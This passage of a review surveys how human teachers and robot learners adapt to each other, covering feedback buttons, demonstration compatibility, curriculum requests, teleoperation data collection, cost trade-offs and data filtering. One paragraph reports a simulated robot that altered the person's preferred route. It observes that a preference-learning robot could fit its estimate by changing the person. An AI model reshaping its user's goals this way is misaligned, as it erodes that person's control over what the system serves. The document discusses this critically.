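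In this experiment, changing the learner alone improved the result, but changing the instructions alone did not. Matching the instructions to the learner didn't reliably give the best result. The learner's advantage also depended on who had played the games, and a designer can't usually count on having the right players.

### A separate button for encouragement

Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to send encouragement, rather than instructing them to stop using rewards for it even though that use comes naturally. Besides letting Sophie accept guidance, they tested a button used only for motivation, in work published in 2008. Cederborg and colleagues recount that people with this button used the reward channel less for encouragement. The remaining rewards were closer to the algorithm's assumptions, and the learner performed better.

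This design changes both the teacher and the learner, but only slightly. The teacher has to sort her messages, and the learner has to leave encouragement out when it calculates reward. Neither needs a detailed model of the other. The design probably depends on the extra channel having some visible effect, since many of Sophie's first teachers gave up on clicks that did nothing. It also covers only the kinds of message the designer thought of, so a teacher who wants to tell the robot to wait will still have to use one of the existing buttons.

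A designer could keep the buttons unchanged and adapt only the learner. Knox, Breazeal and Stone did this in 2012 with an algorithm that can use feedback about what the teacher expects the learner to do next. People don't have to sort their feedback, but the learner has to infer which action each response was about.

### Demonstrations that fit together

A robot taught by several people can perform badly even if each of them teaches well. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a nut and put it on a peg. One person moves the arm across the table and then down, and another moves it down and then across, though neither minds which order is used. A network trained on many demonstrations of the first kind and a few of the second follows the first for most of the route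 but copies the second in a few places, which can ruin the attempt. The paper argues that even networks designed to represent several ways of doing a task have this problem when new demonstrations arrive in small batches.

In one test, a robot trained on 50 demonstrations from a skilled operator put a square nut on its peg 38.7% of the time. Adding demonstrations from the most compatible operator raised the success rate to 54.3%, while adding some from the least compatible operator lowered it to 27.3%.

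To find the conflicts, Gandhi and colleagues trained five networks on the original demonstrations. If the five predict much the same action in some position, the position counts as familiar. There, the compatibility of a new action is

1 − min(squared difference from the predicted action / λ, 1)

where λ is a threshold. With λ = 0.35, a squared difference of 0.07 gives a compatibility of 0.8, and anything from 0.35 upwards gives 0. In an unfamiliar position, every action gets a 1, because the robot has no settled habit there and can use any example.

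The simplest use of this measure is to discard incompatible actions before training, which requires no change from the teacher. With the least compatible operator's square-nut data, this raised the success rate from 27.3% to 37.3%, close to the original robot's rate. Gandhi and colleagues say that filtering makes the result at least as good as the original robot, but their own results don't always support this. In a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, the robot succeeded 24.7% of the time before it had any of the operators' data, but only 12% and 4% of the time after training on filtered data from two of the four operators.

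The fuller method also guides the teacher. She watches five examples in the original style, then records her own while an indicator turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of her actions have a compatibility of 0, the system rejects the demonstration and shows her the three worst stretches next to a similar original demonstration. After each batch, the robot retrains on both the old and new data. The table gives the method's success rates.

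| Task | People | Original data only | With unguided demonstrations | The same, filtered | With guided demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate (real arm) | 4 | 60% | 30% | – | 85% |

Guiding people mattered more than cleaning up their data in these studies, because filtering the data afterward recovered almost nothing. But the largest gains from guidance came from the studies with the weakest designs. In the hammer and egg tasks, the same four people gave unguided demonstrations first and guided ones second, so they also had more practice when they gave the guided ones. The nut study randomly assigned people to one condition or the other, and guidance produced a gain of about six percentage points.

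Gandhi and colleagues say the method's biggest limitation is that it treats the first demonstrator's way of doing a task as correct. If she taught the robot to pour the cereal before the milk, the red light would discourage everyone who prefers the milk first. They restrict the method to tasks people don't mind doing differently, such as picking up a nut with the movements in another order. For other tasks, they suggest that the feedback at least shows a person that her demonstrations conflict with the existing data, so she can decide whether it is worth her time to record enough of them to change the robot's behavior. But demonstrations alone don't show whether she departs from the existing data out of habit or preference.

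### Robots that ask for the next example

A learner can work out which examples would help it most and ask for them. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, a 2010 pilot study by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, the humanoid robot Simon asked with gestures. After each pair of paper shapes, Simon pointed at the piece the teacher should replace, looked towards a group of other pieces and lit up its ears in the colour it was requesting. It chose the example on which the remaining candidate rules disagreed most. The pilot suggested that these requests could make teaching more accurate and efficient, but that teachers might not like how much of the lesson the robot led.

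*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) tested whether people keep teaching better after such a robot stops asking. The simulated arm in the study learns easy situations before hard ones. It starts with one complete demonstration and practises from points near the end of that route. Once it succeeds at least 70% of the time from one point, it can move to another farther back. Meanwhile, it asks the person for demonstrations, each starting farther from the goal than the last. Hou and Eiben compared it with EARLY, a previous method in which the robot asks about situations where its predictions are most uncertain.

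The 26 participants, 13 with each method, went through four phases, giving ten successful demonstrations in each:

1. They taught the arm to push a cube past an obstacle, choosing the starting positions themselves.
2. The robot chose the starting positions for the same task.
3. They chose the positions again, without guidance.
4. They taught a new version of the task with a second obstacle, also without guidance.

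In the guided phase, the median time was about 60% lower for people teaching the curriculum robot, and every one of them finished faster than everyone in the other group. Their median number of failed attempts was 5, against 11 in the other group. Some of the time saving comes from the method itself, since demonstrations that start near the goal are short. People didn't report significantly less workload, which the researchers attributed to an awkward joystick.

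The later phases measured retention and transfer through the success rate of the robot that learned from each person's demonstrations:

| Median result | Curriculum robot | EARLY | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from phase 1 to phase 3 | +15 points | 0 | < 0.05 |
| Success rate after phase 3 | 90% | 0% | < 0.001 |
| Success rate on the new task | 45% | 0% | < 0.01 |

These differences reflect both better teaching and a better algorithm, because the researchers trained each person's robot with the same method that had guided that person. The curriculum method is also the stronger algorithm. In a separate test with one expert's demonstrations, it succeeded every time on the first task and more than 90% of the time on the new one, while EARLY reached about 40% on each. The gap between 90% and 0% after phase 3 is therefore a poor measure of what people had learned.

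The change from phase 1 is a fairer measure, since it compares people with themselves under the same algorithm. The curriculum group typically gained 15 points and finished with a 90% success rate, which suggests that many of them were already teaching well before the robot guided them. Even this comparison is uncertain, because EARLY failed so often that better teaching might not have raised its success rate, and no group practised without guidance. Nobody taught the new task before the guided phase, so the 45% has no baseline.

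People's own descriptions partly support the idea that they learned from the requests. Eight of the 13 people with the curriculum robot noticed that it was working outwards from the goal, and seven said they had adopted the same approach in phase 3. With EARLY, only one person recognised that the robot was asking about situations it was uncertain about, though five said they had changed how they taught.

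Running both algorithms on every set of demonstrations would have separated the two effects. If the curriculum group's phase 3 demonstrations had also helped EARLY more than their phase 1 demonstrations did, the people must have improved. If the later demonstrations had worked better only with the curriculum method, the people would have learned to teach that algorithm, which is still useful but less so when the algorithm changes.

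### A person who no longer needs correcting

*Reciprocal MIND MELD* gives people individual advice, whereas the curriculum robot asks everyone for the same progression. The original MIND MELD only corrected for a driver's steering habits, but in the newer system the robot also tells the driver about them so that she can correct them herself. In driving-simulator experiments, Schrum and colleagues found that this feedback reduced two kinds of error in people's demonstrations (p < 0.001) and that the robot then learned new tasks better (p = 0.045). The second result is only just significant, and neither p-value measures the size of the improvement.

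Correcting for a teacher's errors and advising her can work against each other. Suppose a teacher turns the wheel 60 degrees when 90 would be right, so the system adds 30. The system then advises her to turn further, and she follows the advice and turns the wheel 85 degrees. If the system still adds 30, it learns to turn 115 degrees, which is 25 too many. Without the added 30, it would have been only 5 degrees short.

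This moving-target problem affects any learner fitted to a person's old habits. A learner fitted to treat a teacher's silence as "wrong" will misinterpret her silence once she learns to criticise mistakes aloud and keep quiet about the rest. The problem can arise even without training, because people adjust to what they think a robot understands, as Sophie's teachers did.

Updating the model more often helps, but makes it more sensitive to random slips. Suppose the driver falls 30 degrees short on 20 corrections, takes the advice, and falls 5 short on the next 20. A system that averages all 40 errors will still add 17.5 degrees, which is 12.5 too many. If it averages only the last ten, it adds the right amount. But with random slips of about 10 degrees, an average of ten is typically off by 3.2 degrees, compared with 1.6 for an average of 40. Both versions also assume that the system can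 see her errors, which normally requires knowing the right answer. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* addresses this with a second network that estimates a person's habits as she teaches, without the right answers.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, go further by modelling how the person changes. They point out that work on inferring rewards usually assumes that people's preferences and their understanding of the world stay fixed. In their model, θ stands for what a person currently believes or wants, and it changes with experience:

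θ at the next step = f(θ at the start, everything she has done and seen so far)

At each step she acts by the Boltzmann rule, using her current θ. The robot learns f from recordings of people who are still getting used to a task, by finding the f that makes their actions most probable. It can then plan ahead, accounting for how its own behaviour will change her.

The evidence that ignoring such change hurts performance comes from simulated people. In one simulation, a person and a robot steered an arm towards a cup, and the arm followed the average of their commands. The person preferred a straight line, but grasps worked better from above. A robot that assumed her preference was fixed pulled against her for a while, then stopped resisting. A robot that expected her to learn pushed harder at the start, until she adopted the better route, and the pair performed the task better overall.

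Tian and colleagues ran a narrower test with real people. They fitted the model to recordings of 12 people, then had 10 others steer a real robot arm with hand gestures while software made the arm drift to one side. In one condition, the robot exaggerated the drift at first to make it easier to notice. People's commands were closer to ideal in this condition than when they learned without help (p = 0.001). However, participants were learning how the arm moves, not giving rewards or preferences, and the study didn't include a robot that wrongly assumed they would stay the same.

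The simulation also shows how easily a robot that models human learning could change the goal it is supposed to serve. The robot altered what the person wanted, without being programmed to, because that was the easiest way to finish the task and the researchers had assumed that the robot's judgment was best. That assumption is reasonable for deciding how to grasp a cup. But if it were applied to a robot that has to find out what someone wants, the robot could make its estimate correct by changing the person, which would remove the protection that adapting the learner was supposed to provide.

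### What the teacher can see of the learning

Whether a person adapts sensibly depends on what she thinks the robot has learned. Dallas and colleagues study this in their August 2026 paper on coupling dynamics, which offers a way to classify experiments but contains no simulations or new data from people. "Coupling" means how closely the robot's updates follow the teaching. The robot may learn nothing, learn once after the session, learn after each attempt, or learn continuously, and some systems combine several of these. Dallas and colleagues placed each of 20 papers on this scale twice, once for the robot's actual updates and once for what its teacher could see.

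What a robot has learned and what its teacher sees can differ in both directions. A robot may update at every step while the teacher notices nothing until its behaviour has changed a good deal, so she may go on exaggerating a correction it has already learned. Teachers can also respond to movement that involves no learning. In one study, the robots learned only after the session, but teachers whose robot moved to a new position between demonstrations came to attach more importance to varied demonstrations than teachers whose robot stayed put.

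Dallas and colleagues found that people tended to give repetitive demonstrations in studies where the robot learned only at the end. Adding questions or requests during the session usually improved the results. They conclude that the timing of human input matters more than the amount. This is plausible, but each category has only a handful of studies, which differed in robots, tasks and algorithms as well as timing. None of the 20 studies used purely continuous learning, so the paper can't show how people would respond to it. In the closest study, the robot moved its eyes as if it were following the lesson but didn't learn anything.

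The classification also shows that when a robot combines several kinds of learning, its designers must choose whether to reveal them to the teacher. Showing her each kind helps her understand what the robot knows but gives her more to do, while hiding them keeps teaching simple but leaves her guessing what it knows. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose that the person and robot directly resolve differences in their ideas about the task or each other whenever those differences are large enough to affect the work. If a teacher has started turning the wheel further, the robot could simply ask whether she has changed how she steers, though people don't always notice that they have.

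## What each approach costs as teachers, tasks and algorithms multiply

Whichever side a designer changes, she pays part of the cost once and part of it again for every teacher. A simple formula separates the two:

total hours = F + N × (s × k + H × w)

F is the one-off work of building a teacher model or designing a lesson, and N is the number of teachers. Each teacher goes through s hours of calibration or training k times. She then teaches for H hours, and a share w of those hours produces feedback the learner can't use.

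With a general model of people, s is zero, but each new kind of feedback adds another F. With a personal model or teacher training, s is above zero. If teachers are trained, changing the algorithm can increase both F and k. New tasks also raise k if the model's calibration or the teacher's skill doesn't carry over.

### An illustrative break-even

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a general model takes 2,000 hours to build. A personal model takes 1,000 hours, plus half an hour of calibration per person. A lesson takes 100 hours to design and two hours to complete. Leaving out wasted feedback for the moment, the totals are:

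| | General model | Personal model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 2,000 hours | 1,000.5 hours | 102 hours |
| 1,000 teachers | 2,000 hours | 1,500 hours | 2,100 hours |

Training teachers costs less than the general model when there are fewer than 950 teachers. At N = 950 teachers, the costs are equal (100 + 2N = 2,000). If a new algorithm needs a second lesson and everyone trains again, the break-even point falls to 450 teachers.

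In the first row, training looks best for a household robot with one user, but that row assigns all 2,000 fixed hours to a single home. A manufacturer with 100,000 customers can spread those hours over all of them, or just over a minute each. Every customer would still need two hours of training, which someone who only ever teaches her robot for ten hours may not think worthwhile. A general model suits her better, as long as it describes her reasonably well.

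For the firm, wasted feedback matters far more than setup. If its 1,000 paid teachers each work 1,000 hours, they produce a million hours of teaching, and one percentage point of w equals 10,000 hours. The setup times in the table differ by at most 600 hours. The firm should therefore choose the approach that yields the most usable feedback, even if it takes several times as many hours to set up.

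### How collectors train and check robot operators

The closest real counterpart to that firm is a teleoperation centre, where paid operators control robots remotely to produce recordings that train other robots by imitation. Most of these learners treat every recorded action as correct. Collectors mainly try to make that assumption true by training operators and checking their work.

*AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1,001,552 demonstrations from more than 100 robots, lasting 2,976 hours. The researchers first do a trial run to set the standard for each task. "Skilled teleoperators" then record the demonstrations, and annotators check every one against the standard. The researchers also train a robot on a small batch and watch what it does. One robot paused for a long time before moving, which matched the annotators' complaints about idle time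 in the recordings. The team changed its instructions to operators and cut the idle frames from the data. The paper doesn't explain how operators became skilled, how long that took or what share of their demonstrations failed the check.

Checking demonstrations seems to help. A robot trained on 528 checked demonstrations of wiping a table scored 0.18 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on 482 unchecked demonstrations. The checked set was larger by Bu and colleagues' own figures, though they present the result as a smaller set beating a larger one.

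*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff check its 310,000 two-armed demonstrations. At the end of each day, they look at a random sample and immediately report problems to the operators. They then review the remaining videos against twelve criteria, such as whether the robot bumps into the object, moves too fast or needs a second attempt to grasp it. The team discards bad recordings or collects them again.

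Data collectors disagree about what counts as a bad recording. RoboMIND 2.0 treats a second grasp as a fault, whereas AgiBot World keeps recordings in which an operator drops something and recovers, and labels the mistake. These recordings make up about 1% of its data. AGIBOT, which makes the robots used in AgiBot World, has since released 11,430 recordings, including 1,369 failed attempts by robots acting on their own, because a reinforcement learner can learn from failures. An operator who has learned to avoid every visible error would be well prepared for RoboMIND 2.0 but less useful to a learner that needs examples of recovery.

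Reported training times vary widely. The ten operators for *IMBench* (2026), a set of manipulation tests, practised each task 50 to 60 times before contributing. That much practice is manageable for a few tasks. At the same rate, RoboMIND 2.0, with more than 700 tasks, would need at least 35,000 practice runs from each operator, so large projects can work only if most of the skill transfers between tasks.

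In *COBALT*, Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tried a short general course instead. People used phones or other devices to steer a simulated robot arm. They practised moving the gripper to a target, then turning it, then doing both together, and finally did the same under time limits. With every device, people who had taken the course restarted fewer attempts and finished faster. The team then recruited more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries, who recorded over 7,500 demonstrations in five days. That works out at about an hour of recording per person, so a half-hour course would add about 50% to each person's time.

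Feedback during the work could replace some of the preparation. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) point out that a collector who finds bad recordings only afterwards has already paid for the operator's time. Their system checks each recording for stalls, jerky movements, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and joints near their limits. A language model then turns the results into advice before the next attempt. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received this advice improved fastest, but that person could easily have been the quickest learner anyway.

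Rejection rates would show how much of w remains after all this, but few projects publish comparable ones. *PUPPET* (2026) notes that there is no established standard for validating such data. IMBench discards anything a reviewer rates below 4 out of 5. *Visible Touch* (2026) reports rejecting only three of 400 demonstrations, but its rule ignored whether the task succeeded. The researchers had dropped an earlier review step because it favoured short recordings with less recovery from mistakes. A low rejection rate may therefore reflect a lenient rule more than good teaching.

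### Helping operators without training them

Some of what looks like poor teaching comes from the equipment. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) compared ways of controlling a robot that had to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind it. When operators used hand controllers for every part of the robot, they had to move its base, waist and arms in turn, and the median time was 35.7 seconds. When software moved the waist and a headset steered the base and head, the median was 16.7 seconds. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

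Software can also correct an operator's movements as she makes them. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested one such system, *Residual Copilot*, on fitting gears together. A robot trained on assisted demonstrations grasped the gear in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in nine. When trained on the same number of successful unassisted demonstrations, it grasped the gear six times and never inserted it.

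Like a general teacher model, both changes have a large F and add little or no time per person. The assistance requires knowing roughly what a good movement looks like. That is easy for gears, which fit together in only one way, but harder in tasks where people's preferences differ.

### Practice, fatigue and skill over weeks

Operators keep improving long after a short course would have ended. In the Maniformer team's records, six people raised their output from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Someone who rises steadily from 300 to 900 over six weeks produces a third less than she would at full speed, a loss of two weeks' work. But much of this practice probably goes into handling the robot, so she would need it even if the learner adapted to her. The figures also cover only people who kept collecting throughout, so they would miss anyone who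 struggled and left.

Fatigue limits how long operators can work at a stretch. The Maniformer team recorded how long people could use each display before reporting discomfort, with nine sessions per display. The average was 62 minutes for an ordinary screen and 19 minutes for a virtual-reality headset. The headset average excludes two sessions that ended after three and eight minutes, and including them lowers it to about 16. In 2024, the instructions for *ALOHA 2*, a two-armed teleoperation system, told operators to take breaks of at least two minutes and avoid long sessions. RoboMIND 2.0 uses rotating shifts for the same reason. None of these figures measures how much worse the demonstrations become as people tire.

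The evidence on lasting skill is weaker still. Howard's group tested retention soon after training, and the Maniformer records cover people who were practising all the time. Neither the Maniformer team nor Bu and colleagues report how many operators quit or how well they perform after several weeks away. We can therefore only guess how many refresher sessions a trained teacher would need, which is part of k. A household user might teach her robot for a weekend and not again for months, so a test after a long break would matter more for her than for a professional.

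### Computing a richer teacher model

Training people doesn't increase the computation the learner needs, but using a richer teacher model can increase it a lot. For example, the regret model was slow to compute even in the simple van game.

Simple teacher models seem to work in very large systems. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025) reports that the AgiBot World operators differed in speed and in how direct a route they took. The researchers regarded the different routes as useful alternatives and the different speeds as noise, so they added a "velocity model" that removes only the differences in speed. They report significantly better performance but give no figures. This teacher model is limited because it covers one habit and does not infer what anyone wants, and it would discard a real preference for a slow, careful robot.

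A robot model can be adapted to an individual teacher on ordinary hardware, at least for imitation. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), participants taught a robot to open a microwave, and the researchers adapted π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model, to each person's demonstrations. They trained a small set of added weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. Each adaptation took 10,000 training steps on a single consumer graphics card. A household could probably manage that, but a firm with 1,000 teachers would need 1,000 such runs.

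But this produces a personal robot policy rather than a personal teacher model. The policy copies someone's demonstrations without the difficult step of separating her goals from her mistakes. The experiment shows that a large network can be adapted to one person with modest resources, but it gives no direct evidence about running the regret model or pedagogic inference at that size.

### Filtering out poor feedback

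A designer can also leave the teacher and the learner's assumptions alone and remove the most harmful feedback. Checking whether each demonstration succeeded isn't enough to find it. The Maniformer team trained robots on successful demonstrations, some of which contained pauses and detours. When demonstrations with pauses or detours made up 80% of the data, the average demonstrated path was 21.5 cm longer than in clean data. The robot's own path grew by 19.4 cm, about 90% of that extra distance, and it took 32.6 seconds to finish instead of 25.3.

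Newer filters estimate how much each demonstration helps the robot. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) does this with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. In experiments, a real robot trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best competing filter. In another test, keeping the highest-scoring half raised success to 93.3%, well above the result with all the data. A competing filter reached only 20% in that test, worse than using no filter, because it discarded useful examples.

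The microwave study suggests that filtering can work within one person's data. For each participant, the researchers removed 40% of the demonstrations and retrained the robot, which consistently improved its success rate. But each rate comes from only 20 attempts, so any single comparison could easily be off by ten percentage points.

If a filter removes 40% of the demonstrations a household user gave over ten hours, about four hours of her teaching are wasted. Estimating influence also takes computing time, and testing the result means retraining the robot. *CUPID* (2025), which introduced a similar filter, skipped that test for its simulated robots that learn from images because retraining them needed too much computing power. Many filters also need someone to define good data. *RoboDrop* (2026) sets aside ten demonstrations per task from proficient operators as clean examples. Like Gandhi's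 compatibility measure, such a filter may penalise people who just prefer another way of doing the task.

No filter can supply information that is missing from every demonstration. In another Maniformer experiment, a robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer, but the block started outside its cameras' view. When the operators giving demonstrations already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained robot chose the nearer hand in 53% of 30 trials, which is about chance. Each of those demonstrations was correct, so there would have been no reason to filter any out. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the trained robot chose the nearer hand every time.
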